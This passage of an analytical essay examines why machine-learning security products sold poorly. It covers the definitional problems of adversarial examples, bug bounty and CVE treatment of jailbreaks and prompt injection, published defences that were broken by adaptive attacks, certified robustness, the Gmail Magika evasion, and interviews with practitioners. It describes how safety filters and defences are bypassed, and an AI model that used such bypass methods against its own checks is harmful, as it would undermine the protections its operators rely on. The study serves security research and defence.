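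The toy spam filter blocks any message that scores 3 or more. Suppose *ε* is one added word. In the filter's short vocabulary, "regards" lowers the score the most, but it only brings the spam message from 4.5 to 3.6, so the filter still blocks the message and counts as robust on it. A real spammer isn't limited to one word and can get through by adding "invoice" as well.

An honest email might read "Please pay the invoice into our account. Regards". The filter scores it −1.7 and delivers it. A fraudster then sends the same text with "our account" changed to "our new account". The filter has no weight for "new", so it delivers this email too. This is not an adversarial example under the definition, although a reader who obeys the email may send thousands of dollars to a thief. A more capable filter that blocked the second email would count as having failed, because its answer changed after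 a one-word edit. Nobody can tell from the words alone which answer is right, since suppliers do sometimes change banks.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this problem with handwritten digits. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models that were too insensitive to such changes still answered 3. They also attacked a model whose makers could prove, for 87% of the test images, that changing each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), would not change its answer. When Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within that limit, the model agreed with human readers on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but the model was wrong to keep its answer on those digits. In their tests, the models that were most robust by the usual measure disagreed with people most often. They used digits because no other image task had models robust enough to test, so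 they could only predict the same result for photographs.

A better measure of distance would avoid the problem if it always placed pictures with the same meaning closer together than pictures with different meanings. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure, and so writing the missing rule, is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had one could classify every new picture correctly by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

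### Attackers who knock over the sign

Gilmer and colleagues were more concerned with what real attackers do. Researchers often justified work on tiny changes with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. But the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars need to cope with missing ones anyway.

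"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no real product that an attacker could only attack by making a change nobody could notice. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, need to get past software that recognises the broadcast. They can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Even shifting a whole image by one pixel, which few people would notice, is a large change by the usual measures of difference between images.

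Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for models that read handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within the limits on image changes it was designed for. When they changed only the background of each picture and left the digit readable, the model got every one wrong. Drawing a random straight line across the picture also worked well, typically taking six attempts to produce an error.

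Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with parts of it. He and others had intended the small-change version as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones, and he still thought it could teach researchers something about neural networks. He also argued that in security the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find one and repeat it. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know whether its spam filter or camera is secure, because a model that scores well against small changes may still fail against the changes an attacker would choose.

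### A bank's chatbot waives a fee

Language models make the problem harder because the same words can be appropriate in one conversation and harmful in another. An explanation of how a poison works is appropriate for a toxicology student but may not be for someone who has just described a grudge against a neighbour. Because the model receives only text, it may be unable to distinguish a student from a poisoner who types the same question.

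Suppose a bank charges a customer $35 for going overdrawn, and its chatbot tells her that the bank will waive the fee. No one in this example is acting maliciously. Three different conversations could have led the chatbot to say this.

| What came before the promise | What it looks like | What the bank might change |
|---|---|---|
| She asked about the charge, and the chatbot invented a waiver | A bug | Make the chatbot look up the fee rules |
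| The bank had told the chatbot to settle complaints generously and said nothing about fees | A policy gap | Decide who gets a waiver |
| She typed that a manager had already approved it, which was untrue | An attack | Check the claim against the bank's records |

The promise is identical in all three cases, so a filter that checks only the chatbot's answer can't tell them apart. The categories are also hard to separate. Telephone staff often hear untrue claims about managers, and a bank would normally call that bluffing. If the customer told no lies but asked politely eight times until the chatbot made the promise, people would disagree about whether that was a jailbreak or persistence.

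Suppose the bank also lets its staff waive one fee a year for customers in difficulty. The promise is then correct for some customers and wrong for others, so a checker needs the customer's account history as well as the transcript. Whether the promise is a vulnerability under the CERT definition depends on whether the bank had a policy, even an unspoken one, that the chatbot could not commit it to anything. The bank would probably say it had one. The chatbot's supplier could reply that the chatbot did what a helpful assistant does, and that nobody had mentioned fees.

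### What buyers and sellers could not write down

A product needs a test that the buyer can understand. A tester hired to attack a company's web server either manages to run a program on it or doesn't. Testing a bank's chatbot instead produces a rate, such as 12 unauthorised promises in 1,000 conversations, and there is no standard for what rate is acceptable.

Some firms have had to decide how often an attack must work before it counts. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of attacker text that hijacks another person's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but an attacker can repeat a less reliable attack many times. Suppose the malicious invoice from the furniture retailer example hijacks a mailbox agent once in every fifty attempts. This attack would fall below OpenAI's threshold, but if the attacker sent the invoice to 10,000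 companies with similar agents, it would succeed about 200 times.

The same difficulty makes it hard to write security requirements into contracts. The payment-card standard could require merchants to guard against SQL injection because a reviewer can read the code and check whether it keeps commands separate from customers' text. No supplier could keep a promise that its model will always answer correctly. A supplier might be able to keep a promise that the model will resist any input change smaller than *ε*, but that promise would be of little use to a bank.

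The duty to fix a flaw is also unclear. Lohn and Hoffman describe a bug that OpenAI noticed affecting GPT-3, its main language model at the time. The company could have corrected the training data and retrained the model for an estimated $4.6 million but decided, perhaps sensibly, that the bug wasn't important enough. With ordinary software, a customer who hears of a flaw can usually expect a free patch.

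American law did little to settle the matter. Musser and colleagues found that courts had decided almost no cybersecurity cases on their merits, so there was no clear standard of care even for ordinary software. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, claimed the power to act against firms with unreasonable security, but the extent of that power was uncertain. The commission could also treat inflated claims about a model's robustness as deceptive. Vendors were therefore safer promising nothing, which gave them an incentive to avoid the specific promises the market needed.

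Even people who report flaws for a living find the process unpredictable. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes his experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. He writes that the developers listen, but they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, decide for themselves when to change safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

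### Which flaws earn a reward

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, and publish lists of the flaws they will accept. These lists show which flaws companies consider security problems. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked at the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

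| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Getting at data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Getting past limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but companies agree most about flaws they can describe without mentioning AI. They disagree about whether a model's output counts as a flaw, and most refuse to pay for reports of jailbreaks. Eight companies excluded some AI flaws because the reports showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because testers couldn't reproduce the result reliably. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who typed it, and that preventing jailbreaks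 completely might be impossible.

The earliest AI-related change to a bug bounty program that Piao and colleagues found dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Only three companies made such changes in 2021 and 2022 combined, compared with at least twenty in 2024. So for most of the lag, researchers who worked out how to fool or copy a company's model had little prospect of a reward.

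Companies have also changed what they count as a security flaw as they have learned more. In its October 2023 criteria, Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that victims can't see and that change something in their accounts, but excluded jailbreaks and invented facts in a user's own session. Two years later, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google excluded jailbreaks and, at least under that name, prompt injections from its new scheme. It treated both as content problems that people should report by another route. OpenAI's 2026 scheme accepts some prompt injections but also excludes jailbreaks, except in private contests on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

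### A number for the flaw, and a score

Participants in Musser and colleagues' workshop thought that the CVE catalogue and the CVSS severity scale were probably broad enough for many AI flaws, and saw no need for a separate system. But in January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey by its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results" and that people still had trouble defining AI flaws. The group was still trying to define terms such as "model" and "system".

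By October 2025 the group had drafted guidance on when to assign a CVE number. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), it emphasised that most problems arise in the applications around models. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, goes further, arguing that a model is "behaving as expected" even when an attacker uses its answers to work out whose records were in the training data. It says the system around the model should prevent such attacks.

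NVIDIA's argument would also excuse flaws in traditional software. A web server that ran the Code Red worm was also doing exactly what its code told it to do. The flaw was a vulnerability because the result broke a rule the server's owners cared about, and a hospital has an equally clear rule against revealing who its patients are.

OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and ways around its usage rules (OpenAI, 2025). It also says it generally won't number flaws on its own servers. Much of what goes wrong in a hosted chatbot would therefore get no number even if everybody agreed it was a vulnerability. A security manager who relies on the CVE catalogue will see few flaws in the AI services their company rents.

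Jailbreaks would also need a severity score. Anthropic published a draft scoring scheme and wrote that the field had not agreed on one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the draft to 30 June 2026 and compares it with CVSS. Under Anthropic's scheme, as SecurityBrief UK describes it, a jailbreak is severe only if it gives an attacker something that isn't already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or money that a harmful task needs. Using a jailbroken model to find a software flaw would have counted as a major gain before the flaw became public, but would count for nothing now that ordinary scanners can find it.

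That makes sense as a measure of danger to the public, but it means a jailbreak's score can fall without anyone changing the model. By contrast, the base CVSS score of the Internet Explorer flaw in the first section stays at 7.5 whatever other tools attackers have.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty scheme for AI flaws, uses a formula instead:

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*D*).

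*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the trick works on, and *M* is the share of tested models it works on. *R* reflects how many subjects it works for, and *D* how dangerous the resulting answers are. A trick that works on every tested model gets 4 points for breadth, and one that works on one vendor in five and one model in ten gets 0.65. Breadth matters to a scheme that covers the whole industry, but the bank with the generous chatbot runs one model from one vendor, so it can't use this difference of more than three points to judge its own risk.

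Google has also had trouble judging the impact of jailbreaks and recognising duplicate reports of them. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the company's plan to pay selected researchers to study jailbreaks that its bounty excluded, in the hope of learning how to do both. Duplicates matter because a bounty normally rewards only the first report of a flaw, and they are hard to recognise because two prompts with no words in common may use the same trick.

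### Software has no complete rulebook either

A sceptic could answer that this holds AI to a higher standard than traditional software. No company has a full written description of what its word processor or payroll system should do in every case. Evtimov and colleagues note that security engineers already deal with intermittent faults and with programs too large for anyone to understand. Patches for traditional systems can also be difficult or have drawbacks. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose fixes came slowly and made machines slower.

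Security teams can identify vulnerabilities without fully defining what a program should do, because they usually check whether it breaks one of a few narrow rules rather than whether it is correct. For example, strangers must not be able to run code, and data must not leave without permission. A payroll program that miscalculates a bonus has a bug, but one that shows an employee someone else's salary has a vulnerability, and nobody has to describe perfect payroll software to see the difference. Piao and colleagues describe the same view of AI, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model.

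Companies have already applied such rules to language models. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a public database page of prompt-injection flaws, lists one in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues. The flaw could let an attacker read the contents of a private issue. It received a severity rating and GitLab released fixed versions, without anyone deciding what the model should have written. Microsoft gave a CVE number to EchoLeak, a prompt injection against its Copilot assistant, on similar grounds. A jailbreak, by contrast, may belong under a different type of weakness, according to the catalogue entry for this one, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre.

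The approach suits agents well because they act through steps that ordinary code can check. If the bank lets its chatbot refund fees, it can add a rule that blocks any refund unless the account record shows the customer is eligible. The chatbot may still promise too much, but it can't issue a refund to an ineligible customer. The retailer could likewise stop its mailbox agent from writing to any address the manager has never used. Testers can check either rule, companies can write it into contracts, and a breach clearly counts as a vulnerability.

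Such rules miss some cases. A manager might tell the agent to deal with suppliers' emails, and someone who has hijacked a regular supplier's account might ask for a copy of last month's statement. The agent is allowed to reply and the address is familiar, so sending the statement could be either theft or a routine task. A rule strict enough to stop it would also stop much of the work the manager wanted done. In another case, hidden text in an email might make the agent summarise it wrongly, so that the manager pays the wrong account, even though no data has left and the agent has only written a summary.

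Narrow rules help least with models used only to make judgements. For a spam filter, the obvious rule is to block spam and deliver everything else, which only restates the task. The same is true of face recognition and of most of the image classifiers that researchers attacked in the 2010s. An owner can still write rules about how the model's answers are used, for example that a guard must confirm each face match, but these rules don't make it easier to say which answers are wrong.

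Incorrect behaviour is therefore very hard to define for evasion, hard for jailbreaks and fairly easy for agents that leak data or take forbidden actions. This difficulty only weakly explains some of the gaps in Microsoft's 2020 interviews, where organisations feared poisoning and model theft most. Rules against both are easy to state, since an organisation can say that only certain people may change the training data and that no customer may copy the model, although breaches can be hard to detect. Piao and colleagues found that companies which mention those attacks nearly always accept reports of them.

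Security products can sell without a complete definition of what they protect against. Nobody has a complete definition of malware, and Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often deploy malware detectors assuming that a determined attacker can fool them. Customers still bought antivirus software because it caught a good share of the malicious programs in circulation, and they could compare products by that share. A vendor of model security could also have sold its product using a rough measure, provided the product still scored well once attackers knew how it worked.

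## Did the defences on offer work well enough to sell?

In 2017 a vendor could have sold software that detects adversarial examples and truthfully advertised a 98.5% detection rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured that rate on pictures of handwritten digits for one of several detectors that research groups had just published. They then tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around how the detector worked. Every attempt succeeded, and they had to alter the pictures only about 10% more than before.

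The 98.5% figure would have been fair for a customer whose attackers didn't know about the product, but a customer facing determined attackers would have got almost no protection from what they paid for.

### Defences that failed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't know that a detector was there. Five of the ten added no protection against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. On colour photographs, one type of detector had to wrongly flag 40% of the unaltered pictures to catch 70% of attacks, although its inventors hadn't claimed that it would work on photographs.

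*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. Each defence's inventors believed it would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine depended on hiding the gradient, the information that shows an attacker which changes to an input would help the attack.

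The toy spam filter shows why hiding the gradient is a weak defence. Suppose its owner rounds each score to the nearest whole number. Adding a word that lowers a message from 4.3 to 4.0 leaves the visible score at 4, so a program searching for useful words can't detect the improvement. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can work with the unrounded score instead. Athalye and colleagues used substitutions of this kind to get completely past six of the seven defences and partly past the other.

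They also noted that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Vendors have the same problem with customers, because even after a vendor demonstrates its product stopping a thousand attacks, a single research paper can undermine the claim that it works.

Inventors learned to test their defences against adaptive attackers, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more published defences, although the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single method worked on all thirteen, so a testing laboratory couldn't have run one standard attack on every product and published a ranking. An expert would have had to take the time to study each product.

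Defences against other kinds of attack have also failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists broken defences against backdoors, membership inference and poisoning, the attack organisations feared most in 2020.

Adversarial training did hold up when developers computed fresh adversarial examples while the model was learning. Athalye and colleagues attacked a model trained this way, and it still classified 47% of small colour pictures correctly, where an undefended model would get almost none right. The protection was weaker against kinds of change that the training hadn't covered, and it made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) cites a standard image model whose accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.8% to 63.9% after adversarial training.

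These tests were harsh because they usually gave the attacker a complete copy of the model, which few real attackers had in those years. A defence that failed them might still have stopped a phisher who had to guess how the model worked. But a vendor couldn't have known that without trying the defence on real phishers, and couldn't have promised customers that attackers would never learn how a publicly sold product worked.

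### What a certificate guarantees

Some researchers tried to escape this cycle with certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack below a certain size can succeed. The version that works on large image models is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has an ordinary model classify them all, and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change has little effect on that answer because the random noise is much larger.

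The guarantee depends on how decisively the most common answer wins. Let *σ* be the amount of noise, *p*₁ the share of copies that receive the winning answer and *p*₂ the share that receive the runner-up. Then no change smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the result, whatever method the attacker uses. Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the average. For example, if *σ* is 0.25, the winner gets 97.7% of the copies and the runner-up gets the other 2.3%, the function gives about 2 and −2, so *R* is 0.5.

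An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could make only small changes, such as altering 1,000 of a picture's roughly 50,000 pixels by about 4 steps each on a scale of 255. A sticker on a road sign would change the picture far more.

The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time but not disappeared. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) started with a classifier that was right on 88.6% of photographs. With smoothing, it was right on 82.8%, and both right and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 71.1%. Smoothing raised the rate of ordinary mistakes by about half, from 11.4% to 17.2%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' best figures for the same radius were 67% right and 49% both right and certified.

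Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report 79% and 74% in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They certified only 100 photographs, so the 74% could be eight points too high or too low.

Certification also takes a lot of computing. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each tiny colour picture, which takes about two minutes at their reported speed of 825 copies a second on a data-centre chip. Software that returns an answer without a certificate can use just a handful of copies.

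A certified defence let a vendor make a claim that no future attacker could overturn, which is rare in computer security. But the claim covered only tiny changes to pixels, and the attackers described in the previous section crop the picture or put a bag over the sign. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified radii, the limits on the size of change a proof covers, are typically smaller than changes people would fail to notice. It finds no defence that combines proof, practical protection and the ability to work on large models.

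Privacy is an exception because a proof can cover what the customer wants. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model, usually by adding noise during training. Raff and colleagues accept that it provably protects against attacks that recover training data, and note that it has had many successful uses, although the loss of accuracy can be too great for some. A hospital could have used that guarantee. It is offered by TensorFlow Privacy, the free library that practitioners knew best in 2020 but rarely used. Weak defences therefore don't explain the lag well, at least for attacks that recover training data.

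### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models have so far followed the same pattern as defences for image models. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new paper found that many inventors had tested only against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that kept revising an attack in response to the results, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

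| Type of defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt (3 tested) | Marks or repeats the instructions the model should follow | Over 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks (3 tested) | Teaches the model to ignore or refuse them | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4 tested) | A separate model flags suspicious text | Over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks (2 tested) | A secret test shows whether the text has hijacked the model | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

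The new attacks beat one of the trained models 96% of the time, compared with 2% for the old attacks used in earlier tests. Some of the defences came from companies in the market, including a filter from the startup Protect AI and Google's proprietary filter, Model Armor.

The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

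The table isn't a forecast of what a customer would experience, because Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing resources, and their program had access to each filter's confidence scores, which a criminal usually doesn't. They tested whether a defence could be beaten, and didn't measure how much effort it took. They still considered filters useful, though limited, because a filter is easy to install and stops some unsophisticated attacks.

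Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Many security teams had expected a remedy like the one for SQL injection, and the agency warned that this belief was putting systems at risk, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a language model as "inherently confusable" because it can mistake data for instructions. The agency therefore advised firms to manage the risk through the design of the whole system.

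In 2026, a vendor that promised to eliminate prompt injection would contradict its customers' national security adviser. It could still promise to reduce the problem, but it is unclear how much a reduction is worth.

### A filter that stops 99%

Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

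| Attempts | Filter stops 90% | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Making the filter ten times better only means that the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which may take a few more minutes if they send emails automatically.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, an attacker who sends one message 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not 63%. For small variations on one trick, the chance is somewhere in between.

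An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance than the table suggests. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with about 10% if it stayed at 1%. Nasr and colleagues' search programs learn in this way, which is why a filter's score against old attacks is a poor guide to its score against new ones.

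The defender can react too. A website that closes an account after five blocked messages leaves the attacker a 5% chance of success per account. Facebook's layered defences, described earlier, stopped many spammers before they could learn anything about the classifier. Reacting this way is harder with email, because a stranger can write from a new address each time.

Failures are also not independent when many companies use the same filter. Suppose a criminal sends one malicious email to 10,000 companies, each with an agent that would obey it. If the companies had different filters, each stopping 99% of attacks, about 100 would be hit. If they all used the same filter, there would be a 99% chance that nobody was hit and a 1% chance that all 10,000 were. The average is 100 in both cases, but the second is much worse for a vendor because all its customers could be hit at once.

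A filter that blocks 99% of attacks is very valuable to a company that expects one careless attempt from each criminal, because it prevents almost all the losses. A bank facing a patient attacker gains some delay, which helps only if someone notices the failed attempts and responds.

### Retraining and patching

When an attack succeeds, the model's owner can add it to the training data and retrain the model. This resembles a software patch but is a worse remedy in several ways.

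A patch for a buffer overflow also stops attacks on that flaw that nobody has invented yet, whereas retraining shows the model examples and relies on it to generalise. The trained defence that went from 2% to 96% in the tests above had learned from known attacks, and it failed when the attack changed. Adversarial training partly addresses this by generating new attacks throughout training, but only of the types its designers choose.

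It is also hard to confirm that retraining has worked. After installing a patch for Code Red, an engineer could send the worm's over-long input to the server and see it rejected. An engineer who tries an old jailbreak on a retrained model learns only that this wording no longer works. As Nasr and colleagues point out, testing can show that a defence is broken but never prove it sound.

Cost was another problem. A software patch may be a few lines of code that the vendor writes once. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000. If the extra computing for a robust model raises that cost a hundredfold, a model that costs $10,000 to train would cost $1 million to make robust. A company that retrains every quarter to keep up with its business would pay that four times a year.

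Retraining has one advantage over a software patch, which helps only the customers who install it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace the model for every customer at once. It can update a separate filter even faster, without changing the model. Cheap, frequent filter updates are a more realistic product than a promise to repair the model.

### Gmail's file sorter

The best counter-evidence to this gloomy record comes from a working product. Some of the researchers who broke the language-model defences also studied how Gmail detects malware in attachments. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) targeted Magika, a small model that identifies each file's type so that Gmail can choose a specialised scanner. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. If Magika mistakes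 a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never check it.

The researchers could study Magika in full because Google had published it with the same parameters Gmail used. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Google's permission, they also sent malware through Gmail, only to themselves, to confirm that the attack could beat the whole system.

The researchers then developed a defence that relies partly on keeping some details secret, like a password or encryption key. Against the defended model, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put the defence into Gmail. The researchers argued that a defender should make attacks harder until the model is no longer the weakest part of the system, but they didn't claim to have solved adversarial examples.

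The result is encouraging, but the number of bytes changed is a rough measure of how hard an attack is. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file, so an attacker may be able to change 1,000 of them as easily as 50, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure isn't ideal. The defence also needed Google's own engineers and access to the production system, so an outside vendor would have found it hard to offer.

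For some systems, firms may be able to improve their protection even more cheaply by choosing a simpler model, without paying a vendor. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* tested about 2,200 versions of a model that detects network intrusions. Small models that used fewer features of the traffic resisted attack better than larger models with adversarial training, and remained almost perfect on normal traffic. The experiments used one dataset and three standard attacks, though, and earlier defences have failed once somebody designed an attack for them, so the finding may not hold up.

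### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Like OWASP, the NCSC advises designers to plan for attacks that get through. A successful attacker could do as much damage as someone with direct access to the model's tools. The NCSC recommends reducing that damage with safeguards in ordinary code, which applies its rules the same way every time, instead of relying on keeping malicious text away from the model.

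Suppose the furniture retailer's office agent can also pay suppliers from an account that holds $50,000, and an attacker sends it 100 malicious emails. If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each email, independently of the others, the attacker has a 63% chance of emptying the account, and the average loss is about $31,700. If there is no filter, but the payment software limits the agent's total spending to $500 a day, then however clever the emails are, the retailer can lose at most $3,500 as long as the manager checks the payments every week.

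The limit delays larger invoices, which have to wait for the manager. It also wouldn't stop the agent from leaking the supplier list, which needs a separate rule. Like the narrow rules in the previous section, it doesn't help with models that only make judgements. But where it applies, a customer can understand it and test it in an afternoon.

Limiting permissions is old advice in software security, but published designs for applying it to language models came late. The NCSC names a 2025 paper from Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Companies that put chatbots into their products in 2023 had to work out their own designs or rely on filters.

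Vendors of model-level security are in an awkward position because the most dependable way to protect an agent is to limit its spending or withhold permissions, and neither requires their products.

### Was partial protection saleable?

Email security, like antivirus software, sells without offering complete protection, and such partial protection can be a large business. Cisco, a network-equipment company that also sells security products, reports blocking 9 million malicious emails an hour, but that figure doesn't include the number that got through.

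Antivirus software sold because of the kind of attack customers faced. Criminals sent the same malicious programs to huge numbers of people, so a vendor that had seen a program once could recognise it everywhere. The vendor could cheaply add the program's pattern to its list of known malware, with little effect on how the software treated harmless files. Most customers had seen a virus or knew somebody who had.

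A vendor protecting image classifiers in 2018 had none of these advantages. Few adversarial examples were circulating, so there was no shared collection of attacks that a product could learn to recognise or be tested against. The one defence that had survived testing made the model noticeably worse in everyday use, in return for some protection against an attack that might never come. Most companies would have been right to refuse it, even if the vendor described it honestly. The exceptions were again spam, fraud and malware detection, where attacks arrived constantly.

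Language models made defences easier to sell after 2022. Jailbreaks spread publicly and people reuse them, so a filter can recognise many of them, much as antivirus software recognises old viruses. The filter sits outside the model and affects ordinary answers only when it raises a false alarm. Calypso AI's guardrail, described earlier, was one such filter. The failures of earlier defences also helped vendors sell red teaming. If no defence can be trusted until a skilled person has tried to break it, companies have a reason to pay for that test, and the vendor doesn't have to promise that the model is safe.

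Weak defences explain why nobody could sell a secure model and why products that hardened image classifiers had so few buyers. They explain much less well the lack of monitoring and testing, which were possible throughout the 2010s without a working defence. An honest vendor of filters in 2026 could promise to stop most of the attacks already in circulation, state how many legitimate messages the filter wrongly blocks, and advise customers to limit the model's permissions in case a new attack gets through. Customers might not be able to tell that vendor from a less honest one.

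## Whose job was it to pay for model security?

Throughout the 2010s, companies could have logged the queries to their models and tried attacking the models before release, but someone had to ask for that work and find the time and money for it. Interviews with people who built models suggest that most of them thought this was someone else's job.

### The people who built the models

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers. They recruited them through Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, except for one acquaintance on whom they had tested the questions, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. The participants lived on five continents, had one to 14 years' experience, and worked on everything from sales forecasts to speech recognition. The job offer didn't mention security or privacy,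 so they were less likely than the volunteers in Boenisch and colleagues' survey to have a special interest in either. But Upwork freelancers may differ from the rest of the profession in other ways, and 21 interviews are too few to give reliable percentages.

Nearly half of the participants in a study by Mink and colleagues didn't know about adversarial machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, only one had tested a model for vulnerability to these attacks before release, and none monitored their models for attacks. Mink and colleagues traced this to three groups of barriers: practitioners didn't learn about the attacks, couldn't judge the risk, and worked in companies that gave them little reason or opportunity to act.

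Participants learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which almost never included model security. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. One participant had taken security courses to reassure big clients, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in defending models that a client could have demanded. Three had studied the subject at university, but none could describe a concrete defence. Several others had heard of it only through sources such as podcasts and Reddit.

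Participants found it hard to judge the risk because they tested models for accuracy, which reveals little about how vulnerable a model is to attack. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break a model, which might turn up odd inputs but probably not a sophisticated attack. Another worked for a contractor whose customers could query its models over the internet, but believed an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use an adversarial example. A third built models from sensitive financial data and relied on the security team as the first line of defence. Clients could query those models, so a dishonest client might have extracted some of the data without breaking into anything.

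Even a well-informed practitioner would have struggled to act. Model builders and security staff seldom worked together, and one participant said the two groups lived in different worlds. When the interviewers asked who should deal with attacks on models, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Deadlines were also short. One participant said a bank would refuse to give up accuracy because errors cost it money, so the security staff would have to adapt.

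None of the 21 people knew of any tools for defending models, although several free ones had existed for years. Many said they would first look for protection in the libraries and cloud services they already used. A startup with a separate product would have had trouble reaching these people and even more trouble selling to them, since few managed a budget.

### The participant who saw attacks

One data scientist, P07 in the paper, worked on classified military data for a defence intelligence agency. P07 was the only participant who recalled being assigned a task that explicitly covered attacks on models, and the only one with colleagues who specialised in both machine learning and security. The paper doesn't identify the participant who had the one defence, but P07 seems the most likely.

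P07 explained that the team saw such attacks all the time, whereas they sounded like "a boogeyman" to many engineers elsewhere. The agency's data suppliers were no better informed, and P07's team had to tell them that the attacks were real. Clients often didn't ask for protection either, and the pressure to provide it came from the team's own experience.

Working in defence wasn't enough by itself. Another participant, whose work included a radar project for a defence contractor, considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Two people are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast fits the earlier finding by Grosse and colleagues that organisations where people had seen an attack had more protection.

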